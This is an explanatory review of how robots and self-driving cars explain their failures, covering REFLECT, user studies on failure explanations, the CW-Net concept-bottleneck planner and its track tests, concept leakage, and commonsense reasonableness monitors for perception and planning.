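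Software can detect the contradiction at the crossing by comparing a trace about slowing with a path that doesn't slow. This check misses a perception error that affects both the trace and the path. If a woman is on the crossing but the model's internal representation has no pedestrian in it, the trace may read "Keep speed, the road is clear", and the trajectory will hold 30 mph. Because the text and path agree, the pair would earn the full reward for consistency in training. The trace is also faithful, even though the road isn't clear.

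## Robots that explain failures from their own perception record

A driving model's written explanation can be based on something other than what caused the car's action. Some household and manipulation robots restrict the explanation's source to a software log of detected objects, their arrangement and the robot's actions. A language model writes the explanation from this log without access to the camera images, so an error in the log carries over into the explanation.

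Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, applied the design to kitchen tasks such as boiling water and storing an egg in the fridge.

### From sensor data to a stated cause

REFLECT analyses the recording of a failed attempt in four steps:

1. An object detector labels the objects in each camera image. Depth readings turn each object into a named cloud of 3D points, and a second model picks its state, such as "open" or "closed", from a list.
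2. Fixed rules turn the point clouds into a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and whose links are the relations between them. For example, an egg counts as "inside" a bowl if the two are within 5 cm of each other and more than half of the egg's points fall within the bowl's outer shape.
3. Software writes the graph out as text whenever the graph changes, an action ends, or a sound starts or stops. Each entry gives the time, the action, the visible objects and their relations, the contents of the gripper and a label for any sound.
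4. GPT-4 receives the text from the end of each subgoal and answers whether the robot achieved it. If the answer is no, GPT-4 receives the earlier entries as well and explains the failure.

In one simulated attempt to boil water, GPT-4 found that the robot had filled the pot and picked it up but had not put it on the stove by 44 seconds. The perception record for 36 seconds included an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping, so GPT-4 explained that the robot had failed because it dropped the pot.

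If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, GPT-4 receives the robot's plan, the final state of the room, and a statement that all the actions succeeded. It must then identify what was wrong with the plan. REFLECT can therefore attribute a failure to an action or to the plan, but it has no separate category for a perception error.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on RoboFail, a dataset of 100 failures staged in simulation and 30 with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The table gives the percentage of explanations that human judges considered correct after comparing them with the cause recorded in the dataset.

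| | Failed actions | Bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 88.4 | 84.2 |
| Simulation, with text from the end of each subgoal only | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Real arm | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Real arm, without sound | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| Real arm, with image captions instead of scene graphs | 6.3 | 35.7 |

In simulation, the explanations also helped GPT-4 correct failures. When it was given an explanation, its correction plans completed the task in about 80 per cent of cases. Without one, they succeeded in 42 per cent of cases where an action had failed and 56 per cent of cases where the original plan was bad.

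Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the real arm to perception errors. This is plausible, because the simulated tests took objects and their states directly from the simulator and needed no detector. But the real-arm scores correspond to only 11 of 16 failed actions and 11 of 14 bad plans, which is too few cases to estimate the size of the loss. The apparent benefit of sound comes from three cases.

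RoboFail can't be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to a perception error the robot acted on, because the robot never acted on faulty detections. Object detection was perfect in the simulated tests, and in the real-arm tests a person controlled the robot remotely while only the explainer used the detectors' output. The project's code notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms as *REFLECT*, list integration with an existing control policy as a possible extension.

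In a real-arm example on the project page, Liu and colleagues' system generated the explanation that the robot "mistakenly picked up a spoon instead of the intended knife". If an autonomous robot had done this, the explanation would be accurate but would not identify the cause. The detector might have labelled the spoon a knife, the planner might have chosen the spoon, or the gripper might have closed on the wrong object.

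### A mug labelled as a bowl

Both detectors and explainers make perception errors. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a robot planning system that misidentified an apple as a tomato. *RAIDER* (2025), which uses a language model to explain robot problems, attributes 21.1 per cent of its wrong explanations to grounding errors.

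Suppose a robot is meant to put an egg in a bowl but puts it in a mug, and the explainer's detector labels the mug "bowl". The label passes from the image to the point cloud and then to the scene graph, so the log reads "egg is inside bowl". GPT-4 receives only the text, so it cannot check the label against the image. Whether GPT-4's explanation is faithful depends on which label the robot acted on.

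| Robot's label for the mug | Explainer's label | Likely explanation | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Bowl | "The robot put the egg in the bowl" | Perception |
| Mug | Bowl | "The robot put the egg in the bowl instead of the mug" | The plan named the mug |
| Bowl | Mug | "The robot put the egg in the mug instead of the bowl" | Perception |

If the robot and the explainer both used the label "bowl", the explanation is false but faithful. Anyone who sees the egg in the mug can work out that the robot mistook the mug for a bowl. If the robot recognised the mug but followed a bad plan, the explainer's own labelling error makes it report a failed action that never happened, and an engineer may spend time checking the arm. If only the explainer recognised the mug, its explanation is accurate but omits the misclassification that caused the action.

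The explainer therefore has to use the same perception output as the controller. A second detector can still help catch mistakes, as long as the explanation keeps that detector's labels separate from the ones the robot acted on.

Even with a shared percept, REFLECT could misdiagnose the failure. With "egg is inside bowl" in the log, GPT-4 would probably mark that subgoal as achieved. If the owner reported that the task had failed, GPT-4 would have to find a fault in a sound plan. A corrected plan that again included "put the egg in the bowl" could make the robot put the egg in the mug again.

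### What helps untrained people repair a fault

An explanation written from a log also has to be useful to people near the robot. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied what such an explanation should contain. Their simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but stopped because of a fault. Participants watched six failures without explanations and then 12 more, and tried to identify the cause and a remedy each time. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded 10 because they made no mistakes in the first part, which left 13 to 15 in each of five groups.

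During the 12 later failures, one group still received no explanation. The other four groups learned which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"). One of these groups learned only that, while the other three also learned the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last action the robot had completed, or both.

Explanations that included the reason for a failure helped people identify its cause better than no explanation (*p* = 0.0012) or explanations without the reason (*p* = 0.014). They also helped people choose a remedy, compared with no explanation (*p* = 0.007). Including the last completed action helped too, though the evidence was weaker for remedies. Das and colleagues recommend including both the reason and the last action, but report no significant advantage over giving the reason alone.

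The fullest explanations were especially valuable for internal faults, which leave no visible sign. A narrator without access to the robot's state would have little evidence of what went wrong. Das and colleagues make a similar criticism of explanations learned from non-experts' descriptions, which can't show whether a grasp failed because the arm could not reach or because the software had separated the objects wrongly.

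It is also hard for a robot to give the reason when its perception has failed. A carton hidden behind a box and a missing carton may produce the same percept, one that contains no carton. The researchers could write "hidden from view" because they had staged the failure. A robot in a real kitchen would have to infer that the carton was hidden, and a more faithful explanation might be "No carton detected, and part of the table is out of view."

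Das and colleagues also trained a network to write explanations from the simulated robot's state. Across ten versions, an average of 81.8 per cent of its explanations exactly matched the correct ones in an office that was not in its training data. In a second study, 41 participants identified causes about as well with the network's explanations as with scripted ones. But the researchers had picked the version that performed best on the office scenes and used the same scenes in the study, which favoured the network. The scripted explanations were always correct, so the experiments provide little evidence about what people do when a robot gives them the wrong cause.

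### Separating perception faults from planning faults

Newer systems draw more directly on the robot's own software. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a language model that gets its information from the robot's modules, so it comes closer to using the robot's own percepts than REFLECT, which uses separate detectors. The model correctly explained every tested failure to locate an object and 78.8 per cent of errors in the robot's symbolic state, its record of facts such as whether a condition for an action holds. A vision-language model without this information did considerably worse. The paper leaves a user study to future work.

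Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested how well language models diagnose robot failures whose true cause was known. They made a simulated robot fail to find an object by hiding it, removing it, dimming the lights or using a name for it that the robot did not have. Six open vision-language models received eight camera frames and chose among the four causes. They scored between 17 and 42 per cent, while always choosing the most common cause would have scored 31 per cent. A simple classifier trained on such images reached 91 per cent, so the images contained much more evidence of the cause than the models used.

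Two of the models scored even lower, at 8 and 0 per cent, when they had to state the cause in their own words. When another object hid most of the target, one model's answer blamed the grip, and the other's described a hidden milk carton as visible. But when Pathak and Krishna gave the same two models one true sentence about the scene, the models chose the right cause in 90 and 100 per cent of cases. This supports explaining failures from a written record, but only if the record is correct.

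The record also has to come from the right sensor. When an object slipped from the gripper, the best image classifier identified the cause in about 55 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for a classifier that used force and gripper data. A ten-line text summary of the force and gripper data raised four of the six models above the score they would get by always choosing the most common cause, but none exceeded 54 per cent. Pathak and Krishna did not test planning errors.

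Many datasets use categories that mix perception errors with planning errors. *RoboFAC* (2025) and *Guardian* (2025) both classify handling the wrong object as a planning error. A robot that put an egg in a mug because it misidentified the mug as a bowl would be counted as making a planning error, even though its plan was sound. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 81 failed attempts to the earliest error from which the robot did not recover. They attributed 53 per cent to manipulation, a category that includes both poor grips and errors in locating the target.

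Other papers now count perception failures separately. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark for chemistry laboratories, has a category for them, which includes failures caused by transparent glassware. The planning system in *UniPlan* (2026) failed in about 16 per cent of cases. It missed an object or misjudged a relation between objects in 3.7 per cent of all cases, and identified the objects but got their states wrong in 7.5 per cent.

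*VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, records whether a model names the right type of obstacle in each attempt and whether its planned movement succeeds. Llama-3.2-11B named the right type in about 21 per cent of attempts. Its movement succeeded in 21 per cent of those attempts and 26 per cent of the others, so naming the obstacle correctly was not associated with more successful movement.

When a robot names an object correctly but then fails the movement, the benchmark classifies the error as a planning failure. However, as in the driving experiments, the robot's words and its movement may have separate causes. If the robot stores a list of objects, a more direct test would be to change the object's label in that list and check whether the movement changes.

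### Errors that the log does not contain

A robot's log may contain no sign of a failure. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), misplaced objects accounted for 49 per cent of failures, and 93 per cent of those came from programs that finished without an error. An explainer that relied on the program's error messages would have missed these failures. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) warns that a program's trace contains what the program measured rather than what happened, so the researchers checked examples against video.

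Other sensor data can sometimes expose a wrong label. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes a robot whose software mistook the rectangular opening of a shape-sorting toy for the square one. The robot kept pushing a cube into it with increasing force until the arm triggered a protective stop. The explanation "Putting the cube in the square opening" would have been faithful and matched the movement, but the rising force was evidence that the label was wrong. Adding "pushing harder, but the cube does not fit" would have given a bystander reason to intervene before the arm stopped.

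## CW-Net: a planner that must decide through named concepts

Each unit in a concept layer stands for a named concept, such as "close to cyclist", and the network must compute its final decision from those units alone. The decision therefore depends on the concepts, whereas a driving model that writes out its reasons can plan much the same path if those reasons are removed.

Researchers call networks that must decide through named concepts concept bottleneck models. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024) describes one that learned concepts for explaining driving scenes while learning to predict control commands. CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, instead adds a concept layer to an already trained planner. In March 2026, MIT News reported on a technique that converts any computer vision model in a similar way.

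CW-Net comes from MIT and Motional, a company that develops robotaxis. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, first described it. *Nature* published a revised version with different user studies on 2 September 2026. The equations, track results and accuracy figures below come from the first preprint.

### How the original planner chose a path

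The planner receives a description of the street from the perception system, including the other road users, the map and the route. It then works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, H, condenses the description into *h*, a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
2. A trajectory generator, G, proposes several candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder, E, combines the summary with each candidate to produce another list of numbers, the embedding *zᵢ*.
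4. A reward layer, R, turns each embedding into a single number, the reward *rᵢ*.

In symbols,

*rᵢ* = R(*zᵢ*), where *zᵢ* = E(*h*, τᵢ)

and the car follows the trajectory with the highest reward.

Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. A high reward means that a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do in the same situation.

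An engineer can read the rewards but not the reasons for them. If stopping scores 1.9 and continuing scores 0.8, the car stops, and the only record of why is an embedding made up of unlabeled numbers.

### What CW-Net changes

CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier, C, converts each embedding into scores for named concepts, and a new reward layer, R′, computes the reward from those scores:

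*r′ᵢ* = R′(*cᵢ*), where *cᵢ* = C(*zᵢ*)

The trajectory with the highest reward still wins. A dashboard displays the winning trajectory's concept scores as percentages.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a concept can cause a stop. Suppose there are two candidates and two concepts, and R′ doubles the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and adds it to the score for "close to another vehicle".

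| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| Keep going | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The car stops, and the dashboard shows 80 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle". An engineer can run a counterfactual test on that concept by setting its score to 0.20 for both candidates. Stopping then scores 0.70 and continuing scores 0.80, so the car drives on. The concept therefore caused the stop, whether or not a stopped vehicle was on the road.

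Training reduces two measures of error, or losses, at the same time. The first compares the concept scores with labels for the type of scene. Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss here, which concentrates training on examples that the classifier handles badly. The second loss compares the new rewards with the choice the original planner made. It is a cross-entropy, which in its standard form is

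*L* = −log( exp(*r′ₘ*) / Σⱼ exp(*r′ⱼ*) )

where *m* is the trajectory that the original planner chose. In the example, the fraction for stopping is 0.75. If the original planner also chose to stop, the loss is 0.29, and if it chose to continue, the loss is 1.39. R′ therefore learns to copy the original planner, including its mistakes.

The encoders and the trajectory generator stay frozen throughout training, so only C and R′ learn. Freezing them matters for faithfulness because C's only input is what the original planner encoded. If the embedding contains no trace of a cyclist, C can't learn to detect one. The narrator in the example of the 100 stops watched the road directly, so it could name things that had no influence on the car.

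For the published version, Zewe reports that the researchers trained the concept classifier on 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

Kenny and colleagues compared the planner with and without the concept layer in closed-loop simulations based on nuPlan, and every measure of driving quality differed by less than 1 per cent. The original planner was competitive with the best entries to a public nuPlan contest, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop.

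The two planners have similar driving scores but are not identical, and CW-Net's explanations apply only to the one that contains the concept layer. If a company drove its cars with the original planner and ran CW-Net alongside it only to generate explanations, the concept scores would no longer determine what the car did.

### Three stops on a private track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real self-driving car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver drove manually between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each test, and took over if the car drove unsafely. The dashboard displayed the concept percentages, the planned trajectory, and a map of the objects the perception system had detected. In Motional's account of the work, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes the planner as an earlier experimental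 version with notable gaps.

In one place, the car repeatedly stopped beside some parked cars, shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was causing the stops, but the dashboard showed a raised reading for "close to another vehicle". The driver took the wheel, moved farther from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The reading fell and the car set off.

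This is reasonable evidence that the parked cars caused the stop, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. It is not evidence that the concept caused the stop, because the researchers used a variant of CW-Net whose concept reading was post-hoc. In this variant, C runs in parallel with the planner's reward calculation instead of supplying its input. Kenny and colleagues found that the reading also predicted when the car stopped and started, but the embedding could have caused both the reading and the car's behavior.

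The stop beside the traffic cone tested the causal design. The driver had blamed the cone, but the car stopped again after the researchers removed it. On the dashboard, "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead.

Kenny and colleagues stretched recordings made with and without the cone to line them up in time, then compared them. The car behaved almost exactly the same way in both. The distance between the two recordings was 1.12 for the concept reading and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

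Removing the cone was not enough to establish that the phantom vehicle was the cause. The design is a stronger argument for that, because R′ received only the concept scores as input. A direct test would be to lower the score for "approaching stopped vehicle", as in the invented example, and rerun the planner on the same recording.

The phantom seems to have arisen in the planner. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner matched the place with training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", and so favoured stopping, as in those scenes. But a phantom car in the perception system's object list could produce the same reading. The dashboard map helps distinguish the two, because a phantom in the object list should appear on it, while an error inside the planner would not.

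In the cyclist tests, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, and that speed determined how fast the car went. The car stopped reliably and gave no outward sign of a fault, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent in every test. Over time the driver noticed this and became more cautious. Early tests began with a running start from far back, whereas later ones began from a standstill closer to the cyclist.

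Kenny and colleagues later found that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based software overrode the planner and stopped the car.

A narrator that reported only what the car had detected ("Cyclist detected ahead"), or one that described the road, would have misled the driver here by confirming the belief that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The reason given for the stop would have been true, because the backup system did brake for the cyclist, but it would not have revealed that the planner was about to hit someone.

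The useful information was that the "close to cyclist" reading stayed low when it should have risen. A display of only the concept with the highest reading, or a sentence generated from that concept, would have left this out. The driver also had to know that the system included this concept and notice that its reading had not risen.

The low reading did not identify the fault. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner may have had too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss was ineffective. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports the *Nature* version's more specific diagnosis that engineers had not configured the planner to use cyclist inputs. Without suitable cyclist inputs, adding training scenes or improving the loss would not be enough.

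### Where the guarantee ends

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because R′ computes the rewards only from concept scores. This holds for one step, the ranking of candidate trajectories. Tomov makes a broader claim: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". But in the cyclist tests, which he describes in the same article, no concept triggered the braking.

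Faults elsewhere in the car can produce concept readings that look normal or that fit several different causes.

| Where the fault lies | Example | Likely concept reading |
|---|---|---|
| Perception system, phantom object | A stopped car that does not exist enters the object list | "Approaching stopped vehicle" is high, as for a real car |
| Perception system, missed object | A cyclist never enters the object list | "Close to cyclist" is low, as on an empty road |
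| Planner's inputs | The object list contains the cyclist, but the planner cannot use the entry | "Close to cyclist" is low |
| Trajectory generator | No candidate goes around a parked car | Scores for the best remaining candidate |

When the backup system stops the car, the dashboard has another problem, because its percentages explain the trajectory that the planner chose, which the car is no longer following. The percentages may still be useful, as they were with the cyclist.

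A full explanation of the cyclist stop would read something like "Cyclist detected, planner not responding, backup system braking." The first part has to come from the object list, the second from the planner and the third from the backup system. CW-Net supplies only the planner's part. The dashboard map could have shown the driver that the cyclist was detected, but the driver learned about the backup system from an analysis after the tests.

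Engineers can also put concept layers in other parts of the car, such as the perception system. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, used a concept bottleneck to check the output of object detectors. Such a layer might help show why a phantom vehicle entered the object list, but it would not explain how the planner responded to it.

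Even within the ranking step, the concept with the highest percentage may not be the reason for the choice. Suppose the score for "close to another vehicle" is 0.90 for both stopping and continuing. In the invented example's simple reward layer, the concept adds the same amount to both rewards, so it doesn't affect which reward is higher. The dashboard would still show 90 per cent, and a driver would naturally take that as the reason for the stop.

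To make the reason for a choice clear, the dashboard would also have to display the scores of a rejected trajectory. A message such as "Approaching stopped vehicle: 80 per cent for stopping, 20 per cent for continuing" shows what separated the options, but it is harder to read while the car is moving. As a compromise, the dashboard could display only the concept that contributed most to the difference between the best two options.

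A further limitation, which Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, is that CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's resemblance to training scenes with stopped vehicles but can't explain why it found that resemblance. They propose combining CW-Net with their earlier system, PW-Net, which based its decisions on similarity to particular example scenes. In the phantom vehicle case, a matching example might have helped an engineer see what made an empty stretch of track resemble a queue of traffic.

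### When the number and the name come apart

The concept classifier in the first preprint was often wrong about the scene. On data held out of training, an average of 23 per cent of the concepts it reported were present (precision), and it reported an average of 77 per cent of the concepts that were present (recall). Accuracy averaged 54 per cent, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31.

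If these averages described a single typical concept, that concept would be present in about one scene in six, and the classifier would falsely report it in about half of the scenes without it. A driver who treated every reading above 50 per cent as true would be wrong most of the time. The Rundown notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results also show errors in concept classification.

These errors do not by themselves make the explanations unfaithful. The phantom vehicle was one such error, and reporting it was the correct behavior.

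A harder problem arises when a concept's score has little to do with its name. "Close to cyclist" had a recall of 42 per cent and an F1 score that rounds to zero, which means its precision was below about 0.25 per cent, or one correct report in 400. If such a score changed the car's path, the name "close to cyclist" would identify the unit responsible but poorly describe what the unit had responded to.

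*What's in the Bottle*, a survey of concept bottleneck models, separates the meaning of a concept from how a model detects it in data. CW-Net's design guarantees that the concept scores affect the ranking, but whether each score measures the concept it is named after depends on the training data and the classifier's accuracy.

The driver could therefore infer less from the low cyclist reading. The planner might have ignored the cyclist, or the classifier might have failed to recognise cyclists while the planner responded to this one through another concept, such as "close to another vehicle". Kenny and colleagues had to examine the planned trajectories to establish that the planner was at fault. The driver's caution was sensible in either case, because slowing down causes little delay and a collision with a cyclist may be fatal.

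Concept scores can also contain information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose the score for "close to another vehicle" is 0.704 for one trajectory and 0.696 for another. The dashboard shows both as 70 per cent, but R′ can still give the first a higher reward because of the difference. The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward, however small the margin, so a difference hidden by rounding can decide where it goes. If C has learned to raise the score slightly for paths that bend left, the car is choosing by direction, even though the concept's name refers to distance from other vehicles.

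Very low readings can also hide differences. In Kenny and colleagues' equations, R′ receives C's raw scores, and a separate function converts them into probabilities. If that function is a sigmoid, a common choice, raw scores of −6 and −8 become 0.25 and 0.03 per cent. A display in whole percentages would show zero for both, while R′ could respond differently to them.

CW-Net's labels do little to prevent leakage. They describe types of scene, and every candidate trajectory starts from the same scene. If C only identified the scene, all the candidates would have identical scores, and R′ could not choose between them. The choice therefore depends on differences between the candidates' scores. Some differences may fit the labels, since one path can pass closer to a parked car than another, but a label for the whole scene does not ensure that they do.

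Kenny and colleagues trained C and R′ together, which may have added to the problem. If the loss for matching the original planner also adjusts C, training favors any change in the concept scores that helps R′ copy the planner's choices, even if the scores then match their concept names less well.

The accuracy figures are consistent with leakage. The system ranked trajectories with 94 to 95 per cent accuracy, but its average accuracy on concepts was 54 per cent. The concept scores apparently contained much more information about which path to take than about the scene types they were supposed to represent. The figures don't prove leakage, because many of the choices may have been easy, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes consistently can still supply useful information for driving.

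Engineers could test for leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before R′ receives it. If the car then chose very different paths, R′ was using more than the presence or absence of the named concepts. A small change in driving would be hard to interpret, because rounding would also remove legitimate uncertainty, such as the difference between a 55 and a 95 per cent chance of a stopped vehicle.

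Leakage is most likely to matter in choices between similar paths. It explains large changes less convincingly, such as the rise in "approaching stopped vehicle" before the stop at the cone. Kenny and colleagues found that spikes above 50 per cent in this reading coincided with reductions in speed across their tests. Such a spike is therefore a good reason to expect the car to brake, even though there is often no stopped vehicle ahead.

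### What people learned from the display

The track tests show how one safety driver used the readings. Kenny and colleagues also ran online studies, but the first preprint and the *Nature* paper report different ones.

| Version | Participants | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint | 120 | CW-Net explanation or a generic one | Less agreement with the driver's mistaken belief |
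| *Nature* | 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts | Different amounts of concept information | Better prediction of the car's behaviour |
| *Nature* | 99, after attention checks | Concept explanations or speed and steering information | Better prediction, including in surprising events |

In the study, 120 people followed simulated versions of the three track events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's first idea about the cause. One group received the CW-Net explanation, and the other received a generic explanation of similar length. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 with the generic explanation (*p* < 0.001), a difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

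The explanations led people to doubt a mistaken belief, but the result does not show that this happened because the explanations were faithful. The CW-Net group received a specific alternative to the driver's idea, while the generic explanation offered none. A false but specific alternative might have worked just as well.

A fourth event, which the first preprint mentions but leaves out of the main results, suggests that it would have. Kenny and colleagues omitted the event because the concept named in the explanation turned out not to have caused the car's behaviour. The explanation still swayed participants, who could not tell that it was wrong. Their change of mind would have counted as a success on the rating scale if the researchers had not checked the cause.

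Leaving the event out was reasonable for a study of correct explanations, but the event is important because it shows that a concept reading on the display can look like a reason without being one, and that people will accept it. The three events in the main text can't show how often this happens, because Kenny and colleagues present them as cases where the explanations were useful.

The studies in the *Nature* paper used a more demanding measure, because participants had to predict what the car would do. According to The Rundown, concept explanations improved prediction in both studies. Centrum.cz reports that they helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition. Explanations have the most to add in those cases, since people can predict routine behaviour, such as stopping at a red light, without them.

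The study of 99 people tested causal explanations using recordings from public roads, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving when the researchers collected them. The concept readings therefore did not cause the car's movements, though they may have reflected the traffic well enough to help people anticipate its movements. Readings from the parallel variant might have helped as much as readings from the causal design.

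Testing whether faithfulness itself helps would require a third group that received equally specific explanations naming the wrong concept. If faithful explanations improved prediction and false ones made it worse, the benefit would depend on naming the real cause. These studies compared the concepts with less specific information (a generic explanation in one, speed and steering information in another), so they can show only that the concepts helped more than that information did.

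CW-Net's usefulness during a drive is also limited because its benefit takes time to appear. The cyclist reading was low from the first test, but the driver became more cautious only gradually, over repeated approaches in which the backup system protected the cyclist. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. It also reports that the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. A safety driver on a closed course can repeat an approach until a strange reading becomes noticeable, but a driver on a public road may get only one chance.

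## Monitors, edited scenes and abstention: checking a reason before giving it

CW-Net's safety driver had to approach the cyclist many times before the low reading stood out. Software can check for some faults earlier, either while engineers are testing the car or just before the car displays an explanation. Some checks examine the percept, some examine only the text, and a few test whether the thing named in the explanation affected the decision.

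### Comparing a label with common sense

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, designed "reasonableness monitors" for perception systems and planners whose inner workings are unreadable or secret. A monitor receives only the system's output, such as the description "a mailbox crosses the street", and checks it in four steps:

1. A parser picks out the actor, the action, the object and any surrounding conditions.
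2. The monitor looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts, and assigns it to one of a few basic physical actions. "Crosses" becomes a movement.
3. It looks up the actor and the object in the same way and assigns each to a broad category, such as person, animal, vehicle or object.
4. Rules for the action determine whether the combination is possible. An actor that crosses a street must be able to move by itself, so the mailbox fails.

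Conditions can reverse the verdict. A mailbox that crosses the street in a hurricane passes, because the wind could have pushed it.

The monitor's output states the fact and the rule behind its verdict. For a moving laptop, the text begins "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own" and concludes that the movement is unreasonable without further context. A second version checks driving plans against rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. If the light is yellow and the plan is to go, it reports that the plan is inconsistent with the rule, because yellow means stopping if it is safe.

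In a later talk, *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin adds measured size to what the monitor checks. In an example from nuScenes, an object is labelled "adult pedestrian" and has a box about 0.6 by 0.7 metres and 1.64 metres tall. The monitor rates the label as reasonable, on the grounds that adults are typically large people, usually walk on the street and are about that size. The box came from the dataset's annotations, but on a moving car the perception system would supply both the label and the box, so one error could affect both.

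Gilpin tested the first version on 100 descriptions she had written, half of them reasonable. It misjudged 18, and she traced 14 of the errors to ConceptNet and four to the parser. It accepted a hamburger crossing the street, because ConceptNet listed a hamburger as food and food as an animal. It also rejected ten of the 50 reasonable descriptions, a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. A car could not use a monitor with that rate, since nearly everything a car detects is reasonable, though the rate might be lower there because the labels would be less varied than her sentences. The driving version was right in all 24 combinations of light, movement and pedestrian, as expected, since its rules cover every case.

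She also asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 of the explanations were, which is a measure of plausibility, and the average was 3.94 out of 5.

### Why a wrong label can pass

Suppose a perception system labels a post at the kerb "pedestrian" and measures it as 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall. The monitor accepts the label because adults are about that size and often stand at kerbs. That justification is true of adults in general, but it has nothing to do with why the network chose the label. If the car's display gave it to a passenger as a reason for braking, it would make the wrong explanation more convincing.

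Gilpin acknowledges this limit, noting that image-captioning software often describes a reasonable scene that is not the one in the image. The changing labels in the Tempe crash were also reasonable individually, since vehicles and bicycles belong on roads. A size check might have rejected "vehicle", but "bicycle" would have passed, and only a monitor that stored earlier labels could have flagged the switching.

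A red light labelled green is even harder to detect, because green lights are ordinary. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) uses the behaviour of other traffic as evidence. If the label is green but the vehicles in that lane have stopped, the software changes the label to match. Preliminary tests in the CARLA simulator cover misread lights and undetected obstacles. The method cannot work on an empty road, because it depends on other traffic. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* uses human-written rules for the same purpose.

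Correcting a label also changes what counts as a faithful explanation. If the planner stops because a rule changed the light's label from "green" to "red", the faithful explanation is "Light read as green, treated as red because the cars ahead have stopped." The shorter "Stopping for a red light" describes the road accurately but hides a perception error that an engineer needs to know about.

### When vision, lidar and vehicle control disagree

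In Gilpin's full design, each subsystem has its own monitor, and a program called the synthesizer reconciles their outputs. It ranks four goals: the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort, and efficiency. A passenger counts as safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and there is no threatening object. The definition of a threat is

threat(*x*) ⇔ moving(*x*) ∧ near(*x*) ∧ large(*x*)

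so an object must be moving, close to the car and large. Gilpin's talk applies the synthesizer to a simulated version of the Tempe crash, where the monitors disagree.

| Subsystem | Monitor's verdict | Evidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Unreasonable | The labels are inconsistent | Discount the labels |
| Lidar | Reasonable | A large object is moving | Avoid the object |
| Tactics (vehicle control) | Reasonable | The car is moving forward fast and steadily | Proceed |

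Discounting the vision system removes the label but leaves the object, because the lidar detected it separately. The object is large, moving and close, so it is a threat, and proceeding would fail the safety goal. The vehicle data show that the car is travelling too fast to stop suddenly. The synthesizer outputs "The best option is to veer and slow down", followed by the evidence from each subsystem. This option does not strictly meet the definition of safety either, since it changes the car's speed and direction, but it is a compromise that puts avoiding the threat first.

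This would have been a much better explanation for the Tempe operator than "Bicycle in the left lane", because the operator would have learned that the labels were unreliable and still had a reason to act. But it depends on the lidar monitor having a record of each object's movement that continues whatever the object's label is. Uber's software kept discarding that record, so a monitor relying on it would often have had no moving object to report, and the threat rule would have failed.

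The synthesizer stores its reasoning as a tree of claims and conclusions. An engineer can query the tree for counterfactuals, such as whether, without the lidar evidence, the recommendation would have been to proceed. The tree therefore faithfully explains the recommendation, but it faithfully explains the car's action only if the car follows that recommendation.

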